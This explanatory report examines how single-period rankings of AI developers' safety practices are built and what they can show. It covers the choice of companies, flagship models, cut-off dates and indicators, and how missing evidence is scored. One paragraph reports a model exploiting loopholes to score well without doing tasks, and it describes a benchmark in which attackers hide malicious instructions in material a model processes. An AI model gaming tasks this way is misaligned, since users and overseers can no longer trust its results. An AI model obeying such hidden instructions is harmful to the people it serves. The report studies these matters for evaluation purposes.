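# What single-period comparisons of AI developers' safety practices can and cannot show

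## What a single-period comparison is and who publishes them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies that build general-purpose AI models on how they handle safety. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gave its evidence to seven outside experts, who between them graded the companies in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing, on the American school scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI was second with 2.28, which is a C in FLI's table and a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) followed. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

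Readers have drawn different conclusions from these scores. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, cited the experts in calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world". He then saw a contradiction in the reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more cautious. It said the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, and are more useful to buyers for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products. FLI itself came closer to Krishan's reading when it wrote that Mistral "scored dead last on safety".

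The way FLI calculates the total explains much of the contradiction. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of the six domains. FLI averages the domains and lets its reviewers weigh the indicators within each as they see fit. If they weighed them equally (an assumption), military use would make up one fifty-fourth of the total, a little under 2% (author's arithmetic). A company can therefore do badly on military use and still rank first. Ranking first also doesn't mean that a company does enough, since the reviewers graded against absolute standards and none of the nine companies scored above a C+.

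### One date, several developers

FLI's index is a single-period comparison, which assesses several developers on the same measures as of one date. Statisticians call this design a cross-section. A developer here is a company that builds general-purpose AI models. The assessment date is called the cut-off date, and it is the last day on which evidence counts. The cut-off date for the July index was 3 June 2026, so a policy that a company published on 4 June did not count toward its grade.

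Each measure is an indicator, meaning one question or criterion on which the publisher scores every developer. FLI used 37, including one on bug bounties, the rewards that some companies offer to outsiders who find faults in a model's behaviour. The total score is the single number or grade that combines a developer's indicator scores, such as Anthropic's 2.66. Some indicators concern only the flagship model, the one model by which the publisher judges a developer in that round.

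Tracking the same developers over time requires at least two editions, which are dated releases of a comparison that its publisher repeats. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI ranked fourth with a score of 1.17, ahead of Meta. In the July edition, xAI was well behind Meta. A reader with only the July figures cannot tell whether xAI had a bad half-year or a long-standing weakness. A reader with both editions can see that xAI fell, but the index also added two indicators and a reviewer between them, which can also change scores.

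Comparing developers is also different from comparing models, because a single grade for a developer can hide differences between its models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the startup Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a benchmark in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model has to process. The attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tested for exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task, and it did so in 62.8% of the scenarios.

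### Commitment, practice, disclosure and outcome

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone break into a computer network. That promise is a commitment, a statement of what the developer will do. Before the next release, its staff run the test, find that the model helps more than it should, and add a filter. Running the test and adding the filter are practice, which is what the developer does. The company then posts a report on the test, which is a disclosure, something it makes public about its practices. Later, a would-be intruder asks the model for help, gets nothing usable and gives up. The avoided break-in is an outcome, and probably nobody outside the company hears of it.

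Any of these can occur without the others. xAI has a safety framework, a published policy on how a developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. In that framework, xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that xAI nevertheless released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. An outsider could see the commitment and the missing disclosure, but could not tell from the missing card whether xAI had run the tests.

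A company may also have good practices that it doesn't disclose. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises the companies had made to the US government. Eleven scored 0% on the promise to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no company document good enough to show the practice. A company that guards its weights well has reason not to explain how, so some of the companies that scored zero may have sound security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other zeros may arise because the promise hardly applies to companies that build few models of their own.

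### Five claims of rising strength

A reader can draw at least five claims from a table of scores, each asking for more evidence than the one before. With Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the July index as the example, they are:

1. The developer had published or done a particular thing by the cut-off date. Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy by 3 June 2026, and Google DeepMind had not.
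2. It scored higher than another developer on this index. Anthropic has 2.66 and Google DeepMind 2.01.
3. Its practices were better in that period. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic tested its models and governed itself more carefully than Google DeepMind did.
4. It is lastingly better. The gap would turn up again next year, with new models and a fresh panel.
5. Its practices make its systems safer. People come to less harm from Anthropic's models than they would if Anthropic worked the way Google DeepMind does.

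Anyone can check the whistleblowing policy and the two totals against what FLI published. To conclude from them that one company has better practices, we have to assume that the companies' documents match their conduct and that the indicators measure the practices that matter. Showing that a difference lasts requires more than one edition. A claim about safety requires a record of failures and some idea of what would have happened under other practices.

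One of these claims can also be true when another is false. A secretive company with strong internal controls could have better practices than another company but a lower score, and Stelling and colleagues concede that this could happen in their own ratings.

A higher score on one index does not establish that a company has better safety practices overall. Stelling and colleagues rate Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. They note that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. FLI's July index also puts Google DeepMind ahead, by 2.01 to 1.32. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's higher score in their ratings to its framework's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework relies on phrases that leave the company free to decide later. The other two scorecards also count things outside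 the framework, such as safety research. A claim that one company is "better" can therefore be checked only if it specifies what the company is better at, such as writing firm commitments or doing research.

The sections that follow test each of the five claims.

### The main comparisons

Comparisons of this kind are older than AI companies' current safety policies. Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that published its first Corporate Accountability Index in 2015, scored internet and telephone companies on what they disclosed about their treatment of free expression and privacy. The AI indices work similarly, with a fixed list of questions and a public score for each company.

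Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates only safety frameworks. They rated the frameworks of the 12 companies that published one after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024. They took each framework at face value, so their ratings measure commitments.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores companies on disclosure ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The computer company IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney each scored 14. Readers can infer little about a model from a high score, because a system can perform well with little transparency or poorly with a lot, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para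 40 pontos* (2026) explains.

AI Lab Watch was a one-man project by Zach Stein-Perlman, who listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and collected public information on what they were doing. In the scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), Google DeepMind had the best result on planning for dangerous capabilities, at 26%, and four of the seven companies had 0%. Stein-Perlman had doubts about the figures himself, and when he announced the current version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he mostly saw it as "a collection of information". A reader asked what a score of 100%, 50%, or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

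Wang and colleagues turned the text of the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. Unlike in the other comparisons, the companies had in effect agreed to the criteria beforehand. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

| Comparison | Publisher | Latest date | Companies | Indicators | Kind of evidence | Form of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | 9 | 37 | Public documents, outside benchmarks, press reports and a company survey | Letter grade and a number from 0 to 4.3 |
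| Safety framework ratings | SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | 2025 study; ratings updated July 2026 | 12 in the study | 65 in the study | Published safety frameworks only | 0 to 100% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers (Wan and colleagues) | December 2025 | 13 | 100 | Companies' own transparency reports; for six companies, material the researchers gathered | Points out of 100 |
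| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Unmaintained since September 2025 | 7 | Actions in seven weighted categories | Public information | 0 to 100% |
| White House commitments | University researchers (Wang and colleagues) | 2025 study; evidence to 31 December 2024 | 16 | 30 | Companies' own public documents | Yes or no on each indicator, then 0 to 100% |

### What the publishers want to achieve

Publishers mostly want to change what companies do, and they use measurement to do it. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's stated objective, which is to make frontier AI safer through better risk management and to hold the companies more accountable. SaferAI pursues these outcomes by scoring companies' commitments.

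One way a comparison might work is by showing that a practice is feasible. Once one company has committed to outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to call the idea impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied, for each of the 65 criteria, the best provision in any of the 12 frameworks would score 51%. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting wording that already exists. The 51% figure is weaker evidence about conduct, because it shows that some company has written down each provision but not whether any single company could carry them all out together.

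Comparisons can also influence companies through their reputations. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly where their name affects hiring or relations with regulators. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, said its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). As evidence, he said that more than half the companies now answer it (five of the nine did in 2026). But he is speaking for his own index, and xAI, which had answered before, did not answer in 2026.

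Wan and colleagues suspect that the pressure from rankings has limits. They ranked five large companies, including Google and OpenAI, in the middle of their table, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad rank but have little reason to seek a very good one. Pressure can also distort the measurement, because a company that cares about its grade may write strong commitments mainly for its reputation, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a rating of documents will reward it for doing so.

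The academic indices are aimed more directly at policymakers. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether voluntary promises to a government have any effect, and they used their scores to argue that future promises should be precise, tailored to the type of company making them, and publicly verifiable. Wan and colleagues hope to inform journalists, customers and investors as well.

Such purposes affect what a publisher counts as good practice. Axios notes that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers like itself, which let customers download a model and add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some force where an indicator covers controls that customers are supposed to supply. But it does not explain why Mistral, according to both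 Stelling and colleagues and FLI, has not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

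## Choosing the companies, the models and the cut-off date

Mistral came last in FLI's July index but did not appear in the December edition, where Alibaba Cloud came last. Before scoring companies, a publisher has to decide which ones to compare, which of their models to examine and when to stop collecting evidence. Each decision can change a company's rank even if its behaviour stays the same.

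### Which companies

The Future of Life Institute mainly selects companies that have released the most capable models available, or that did so in the past and still invest in new ones. For the July edition, it used the leaderboard of 11 April 2026 from Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The argument for selecting by capability is that the most capable models could do the most damage, so the public has most reason to know how their developers behave. But votes show which answers people like, which is an imperfect guide to what a model could do if misused.

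The rule also leaves room for discretion. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on 11 April, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). FLI had made the same exception for Meta in December, for the same reason. Mistral, the only European company, may owe its place to the regional rule. DeepSeek and Mistral took the bottom two places, so the companies with the weakest case for inclusion on capability alone largely set the low end of that edition's ranking.

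New entrants also affect the average. The mean score fell from 1.56 in December to 1.27 in July, but the eight companies in both editions averaged 1.39 in July. Adding Mistral therefore accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.28 fall (author's arithmetic).

Stelling and colleagues included only companies that had published a safety framework, which left the twelve that had kept their Seoul promise to do so. Sixteen companies made the promise in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of those frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Eight signatories had therefore published no framework by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six such companies in a footnote, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, which FLI lists as Z.ai. They add that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

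This rule suits a study of documents, because raters have nothing to read if a company has no framework. It also brings in smaller companies, such as Magic and Naver, whose frameworks may contain provisions that larger companies could copy. But the company ranked last is only the worst of those that published a framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and someone who sees only the table might think that Mistral, which was left out, had done better. FLI counts the lack of a framework against a company. In its safety-frameworks domain, it graded four companies that had none. It gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, partly because those two had dedicated safety teams.

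Stelling and colleagues rated every company that had published a framework, including G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. They disclose this connection only in the footnotes. G42 came third with 24%.

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports. Seven agreed, half as many as in 2024. The researchers also scored six of the companies that had not submitted reports, chosen for their importance: Anthropic and xAI for their technical position, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral for Europe, and Midjourney for image models. The other ten received no score. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and one company said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

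Inviting companies widely produces a more varied group than a capability leaderboard would, but it also meant that companies that refused to take part were treated very differently. xAI submitted nothing and was ranked joint last, while Microsoft declined and was left out. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. All three volunteered and sell mainly to businesses, and none appears in FLI's index or SaferAI's ratings.

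Wang and colleagues used the simplest rule and scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The researchers had no discretion over the list, and no company could avoid a score by staying silent. But some signatories largely do not develop models, and the companies signed at different times. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, five months before the cut-off date for evidence. Apple's late signature explains at most part of its last place, because the researchers searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so Apple could earn credit for work it did before signing.

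The table below shows how the choice of companies affects the average and last place. The author calculated the mean for FLI and the figures in the last two columns.

| Comparison | Average | Different choice of companies | Average then | Last place then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 1.27 (mean) | Leave out DeepSeek and Mistral | 1.52 | xAI, with 0.65 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 18% (median) | Count the eight signatories without a framework as 0% | 10.5% | Eight companies tied at 0% |
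| Wan and colleagues | 41 out of 100 (mean) | Leave out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs | About 30 | xAI and Midjourney, with 14 (no change) |
| Wang and colleagues | 53% (mean) | Keep only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | At least 64% | A company with at least 60% |

The zeros in the second row are an assumption, although SaferAI's scale does give 0% to a framework that does not mention a criterion. None of these alternatives is more correct than the original, but they show that an average such as 18% or 53% describes a particular list of companies, not the whole industry.

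We can remove some of this effect by comparing only companies that appear in both tables. FLI ranks xAI seventh of nine, and SaferAI ranks it joint eighth of twelve, with Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both tables, and xAI comes last of these five each time. So the two publishers agree about xAI more than its published ranks suggest.

### Which model

Most developers offer several models, and scoring all of them would take a lot of work. Wan and colleagues had two people score each of 100 indicators for 13 companies, and the edition took them a year. They therefore applied a flagship rule, under which one model represents each company. Each participating company chose its flagship as of May 2025 in consultation with the researchers, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Stanford CRFM (2025), the university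 research centre that hosts the index, lists the models, which include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

There are good reasons for the rule besides cost. A developer's flagship usually has the most users and the greatest potential for harm, and taking one model from each company stops a company with a dozen products from taking up most of the table. The criteria also make it harder for a company to put forward the model it has documented best.

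Two publishers can pick different flagship models for the same company. FLI published an edition of its index in December 2025, the same month that Wan and colleagues published theirs. FLI judged OpenAI by GPT-5, Anthropic by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI by Grok 4. Both indices used R1 for DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 for Google, though FLI specified the Pro version. FLI graded Meta but listed no flagship for it. If the two indices disagree about OpenAI, part of the reason may be that Wan and colleagues examined o3 and FLI examined GPT-5.

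The flagship rule can also hide inconsistencies in a company's practices. Stelling and colleagues observe that model cards differ in depth even between models from the same company, which is one reason they left them out of their ratings. The missing model card for xAI's Grok 4, for example, could not affect xAI's transparency score because Wan and colleagues had fixed their choice of models in May 2025, before Grok 4 came out, and judged xAI by Grok 3.

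Companies sometimes do more safety testing on an older model than on their flagship. METR describes uplift trials in which Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. In December 2025 FLI judged Anthropic by the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted the lack of such a trial in Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment as a deterioration. FLI's approach is defensible, since a trial on an older model is weak evidence of what a more capable one can do. But a reader who learns only that the flagship had no trial could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had never run one.

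A publisher could instead score every model that a company released during the period and report the range. Suppose a company's report on one model earns 80 points and its report on the next earns 20. Scoring only the flagship would give the company either 80 or 20. The range would show that its documentation was inconsistent, which may matter more to a customer who uses the poorly documented model.

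The choice of model matters more for some indicators than for others. FLI's risk-assessment domain concerns the flagship, so a new flagship can quickly change the grade. A whistleblowing policy covers a company's staff whichever model they work on. The choice has little effect on SaferAI's ratings, because they assess safety frameworks, which normally apply to several models.

### Which day

With a single cut-off date, every company has the same deadline and readers know exactly which evidence could count. FLI uses one, which was 8 November 2025 for its December edition.

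Other publishers are less strict about cut-off dates. When a company changed its framework during the assessment, Stelling and colleagues rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. This kept their ratings more current, but Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 still came too late to be included. Wan and colleagues fixed the models in May 2025 but let companies respond to their initial scores in August and September. On average, each company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on about 19 of the 100 indicators. The published scores are therefore for models chosen in May but reflect information that companies supplied up to four months later.

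Even a strict publisher can use different dates for different stages of an assessment. For its July edition, FLI used the leaderboard from 11 April, sent out its survey on 20 April and stopped accepting evidence on 3 June. DeepSeek released its V4 model after FLI had selected the companies. V4 might have put DeepSeek back in the top ten, and the company would then have qualified without an exception.

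Companies also keep releasing models between the cut-off date and publication. FLI warned in its December edition that the evidence did not cover recent releases such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so half of the eight companies had released a newer model by the time readers saw the grades. The introduction to the July edition discusses government restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model, which OpenAI previewed on 26 June, more than three weeks after the cut-off date. A reader could easily assume that the panel had considered Sol when it graded OpenAI.

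The gap was longer for Wang and colleagues, who stopped gathering information on 31 December 2024 and published in August 2025. Their scores do not cover any model released in between.

A common deadline also affects companies differently if they release models at different times of year. In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, each release a model every 12 weeks and publish a safety report with it, written to the best standard of the day. That standard is rising, so each six-week delay in publication adds 5 points to a report's score. The companies differ only in that Birch releases its models six weeks after Alder.

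| Cut-off date | Alder's latest report | Alder's score | Birch's latest report | Birch's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 5 January | 50 | 16 February | 55 | Birch |
| 13 April | 30 March | 60 | 16 February | 55 | Alder |
| 25 May | 30 March | 60 | 11 May | 65 | Birch |

Birch looks like the more careful company if the cut-off is 2 March. Alder looks more careful six weeks later, and Birch is ahead again six weeks after that. The company that published most recently leads each time, although neither has changed its habits. If the publisher scored both companies on 2 March and 13 April and averaged the results, each would get 55.

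The timing of releases relative to the cut-off date can explain only some of the differences between companies. It affects indicators that depend on a release, such as a report on dangerous capabilities, but has little effect on indicators of a company's legal structure. It could plausibly reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) in FLI's July index, but it is very unlikely to account for the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and Mistral (0.33). A company that never publishes reports will score badly whatever the cut-off date.

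### Four checks for the reader

Anyone can check these choices before relying on a rank. xAI's fourth place in FLI's December 2025 edition serves as an example.

- Who was eligible? FLI graded eight companies, seven from a top-ten leaderboard and Meta by exception. Fourth place therefore meant fourth of eight, and it says nothing about how xAI compared with Microsoft or Amazon. The names of missing companies are often in a footnote, if the publisher gives them.
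- Which model? FLI judged xAI by Grok 4. The grade is a poor guide to any other xAI model on the indicators that concern testing.
- Which day? The evidence closed on 8 November 2025, and FLI had chosen the companies from a leaderboard of 8 October. The date on the cover was December.
- What came out just afterwards? xAI released Grok 4.1 before the index appeared. FLI printed a list of such releases below its key findings. Where a publisher does not, the companies' own release announcements for the weeks after the cut-off will usually fill the gap.

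## Choosing the indicators and gathering the evidence

After fixing the companies, models and cut-off date, a publisher has to decide what to ask about each company. The main comparisons took their questions from different places. Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describe them as an aspiration that AI companies may not yet be able to meet. Wang and colleagues based their indicators on the White House commitments, whose wording made some of the indicators very broad, such as whether a company protects children. The Future of Life Institute focused its 37 indicators on subjects where it could find meaningful differences between companies.

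Choosing indicators by the available evidence makes scoring easier, but it leaves out whatever companies keep private. FLI says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks, but a company could test thoroughly whether its model can break into other people's networks and still defend its own servers poorly.

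The 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index cover the resources that go into a model (34 indicators), the model itself (30) and its use after release (36). Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter for 2025. For example, a company could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically optimised in the later stages of training.

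Some indicators cannot affect a ranking because every company gets the same result. FLI found that no company had run an uplift trial on its flagship model. All 13 companies in the transparency index earned the point for publishing a log of changes to their model, and none disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such results still describe the industry, and a government deciding what to regulate may care more about a practice that every company neglects than about how the companies rank.

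### Six kinds of evidence

The table gives one real indicator for each kind of evidence that the publishers use. The author assigned the labels in the third column.

| Kind of evidence | Example of an indicator | What it measures | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Does the safety framework define the most risk the company will accept? (Stelling and colleagues) | Commitment | The company |
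| Model report | Did the company test the model's risks before release and publish the results at release? (Wan and colleagues) | Disclosure | The company |
| Company survey | Did independent outsiders test the model before release? (Future of Life Institute) | Practice, in the company's own account | The company |
| Outside benchmark | How did the model do on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark? (Future of Life Institute) | Behaviour under test, as a stand-in for outcome | The benchmark's developers |
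| Press reports | What serious incidents have involved the company's products, and how did it respond? (Future of Life Institute) | Outcome, and practice afterwards | Journalists and their sources |
| Whistleblower accounts | Can staff safely report concerns, judging by past cases? (Future of Life Institute) | Practice | Current and former staff |

Companies write their own policy documents, model reports and survey answers, so they decide what goes into most of the evidence. Their interests affect what they publish. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published test results on what their models can do, but only four published results on risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

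FLI's survey has 35 questions, many of them on subjects where there is little public information, such as whistleblowing and outside testing. In the 2026 version, FLI also asks whether outside testers have financial ties to the company. The answers can fill these gaps, but FLI has no way to verify them.

Benchmark results, which FLI describes as safety outcomes, are better seen as a stand-in for outcomes, because nobody is harmed or protected while a model answers test questions. A developer does not write the questions, although it could train a model to do well on a public benchmark. Some of FLI's reviewers were unimpressed by good results and described passing as clearing "basic functionality".

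FLI credits investigative journalists with uncovering practices that companies had not disclosed. Press coverage is probably uneven, though, because reporters have more reason to investigate a chatbot with millions of users than a model sold to a few businesses.

Whistleblowers may have seen a company's practices at first hand, but the company can discourage them from speaking. FLI judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. If no whistleblower has come forward at a company, its staff may have had nothing to report or may have been afraid to speak.

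### When a company publishes nothing

Most of these publishers treat missing evidence as a failure. Stelling et al. and Wang et al. score it as zero, and Wan et al. withhold the point. FLI has no such formal rule, but its reviewers gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, and FLI says these companies offered little or nothing to assess.

A publisher could instead ignore the blanks and average the rest, but that would reward companies for withholding evidence. Suppose a company published evidence on only five of the 30 White House indicators and met all five. It would score 100% if the publisher ignored the blanks and 17% if blanks counted as zero (author's arithmetic).

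The publishers also defend the rule on principle. Wang and colleagues argue that scoring companies only on what they choose to publish is fairer because each company then controls its own score. The companies had also made their promises in public and said they supported transparency. Stelling and colleagues say they designed their criteria around practices companies ought to document publicly. They accept that a detailed commitment may expose a company to legal liability, but consider this part of the accountability a framework should provide.

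These are good reasons to give a company that discloses nothing a low score for disclosure. They don't show that its practices are poor, because a careful company that discloses nothing gets the same zero as a careless one.

The hardest case is the security of model weights, where companies have good reason for secrecy. Wang and colleagues report scores of 0% for 11 of the 16 companies, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%. The researchers checked whether each company kept its weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limited access to the staff who needed it. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to other businesses, but it scored zero on insider threats because nothing public showed that it used such a programme for its own AI systems. It may use one, but a company with no protection at all would have received the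 same score.

Later evidence shows that a company that scored zero can earn a point once it is willing to describe its practices publicly. The 2025 transparency index asked whether companies disclose their measures against the theft of model weights, and eight of the 13 did. IBM was one of the eight (author's inference from the published subtotals), after scoring 0% in the White House study. It may have introduced its protections in the meantime, or it may have had them all along and only now described them. Meta scored nothing both times. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google earned the point even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information, which weakens the case for disclosing nothing on security grounds.

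A zero can also cover different findings. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but got no point for them because it did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Palantir got no point because Wang and colleagues found no relevant evidence. The two companies look the same in the table of scores, and a reader can distinguish them only by checking the separate tables in which Wang and colleagues justify each score.

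Researchers also sometimes miss evidence that is public. Wan and colleagues searched for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports, and had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. The team combined the two sets of findings, so its zeros are more trustworthy than those from a single search, but a zero still means only that nobody found adequate evidence.

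### When an indicator does not apply

Wang and colleagues did the opposite for some indicators, awarding the points automatically when the indicator did not apply to a company. One of the White House commitments concerned labelling AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for it. Only eight companies made models that produce audio or images, and six of them got full marks. The other eight companies with full marks made no such models (author's arithmetic).

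This commitment accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so automatic marks can add 13 percentage points to a company's total. A company that made no audio or images and published nothing would have scored 13%. Apple also scored 13%, but it earned all of its marks on other indicators.

The decision about how to score an indicator that does not apply to a company can matter a lot, as Palantir's scores show. The text of the study lists Palantir among the 11 companies with 0% for the security of model weights. The tables give it 100% because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models. That leaves ten companies with 0%. The average for weight security is 17% in the abstract, which matches counting Palantir as 0%, and 22.9% in the results section, which matches counting it as 100% (author's arithmetic). Palantir's total is 37% in the text and 47% in the table of indicators,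 and the three points for weight security account for the whole difference.

A publisher could also leave inapplicable indicators out of the calculation. The table below applies three possible rules to Wang and colleagues' published scores for individual indicators. The figures in the last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Company | Inapplicable indicators | Full marks for them | Zero for them | Leave them out |
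|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 80% | 67% | 76.9% |
| Google | 0 | 77% | 77% | 76.7% |
| Palantir | 7 | 47% | 23% | 30% |

Anthropic is ahead of Google under the published rule, well behind if inapplicable indicators count as zero, and nearly level if the publisher leaves them out. Leaving them out seems fairest, since a company should neither gain nor lose from an indicator that has nothing to do with its products. But companies are then no longer scored on the same list, and somebody has to decide which exemptions are genuine. A company that makes no images is clearly exempt from watermarking them, but it is harder to decide whether a company that adapts another firm's model needs its own programme to protect the weights.

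### Taking companies at their word

Anyone who compares companies has to decide whether to believe what they publish. FLI says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. The ratings by Stelling and colleagues have a similar limitation, because a company that breaks its promises can get the same score as one that keeps them.

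xAI is their own example. Besides releasing Grok 4 without a model card, it changed its safety framework soon afterwards. A draft had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework appeared in August without those limits. Someone who reads only the final version would find no limit that Grok 4 had exceeded.

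Even a promise that a company keeps may achieve little. Under the SaferAI criteria, a framework earns credit for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good. A company could earn credit for defining a threshold at which it will add safeguards, but set it so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. It could also earn credit for promising outside audits, but choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

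Publishers reject some of the companies' claims. Salesforce presented its bug bounty programme as evidence that it had kept its White House promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit, because Salesforce did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. But for consistency, they credited companies for positive steps without subtracting anything for contrary behaviour. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The point therefore shows that Meta did something relevant, but not that children are safer.

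### Companies that answer and companies that don't

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered FLI's 2026 survey, and they are the top five of the nine companies. Their average score is 1.83, against 0.58 for the four that did not answer. There are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine, so if answering were unrelated to rank, the respondents would be the top five only once in 126 times (all author's arithmetic).

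The figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, partly because someone noticed the pattern after seeing the results. The match also depends on Z.ai, which placed fifth with 0.88, finishing ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which scored 0.87. If those two had swapped places, the chance of a match at least that close would have been one in 63.

Z.ai may even rank fifth because it answered the survey. FLI counts answering as one of the ten indicators in its information-sharing domain. If we assume reviewers weighted the ten equally, that indicator alone could account for up to 0.07 of a point in the total, seven times Z.ai's lead. This is far too small to explain the 1.25-point gap between the two groups.

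The transparency index has a similar pattern. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 out of 100, and the six whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25 (author's arithmetic). IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for much of the difference. The other four companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 36.

One explanation is that answering raises scores. A company that answers can describe practices that outsiders would never find and correct mistakes. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the discussions that followed raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and by 19 points for AI21 Labs. The researchers made a few of the score changes to apply their criteria consistently, but most came directly from what companies told them.

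The other explanation is that developers with better practices are more likely to respond. A company with a whistleblowing policy and a large safety team has more to report and more people to write the report, while one with little to show has a reason to stay silent. Anthropic's result fits this explanation better than the first. Anthropic did not write its own report for the 2025 edition, yet Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks it second among the six companies scored in all three editions, ahead of Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all wrote theirs.

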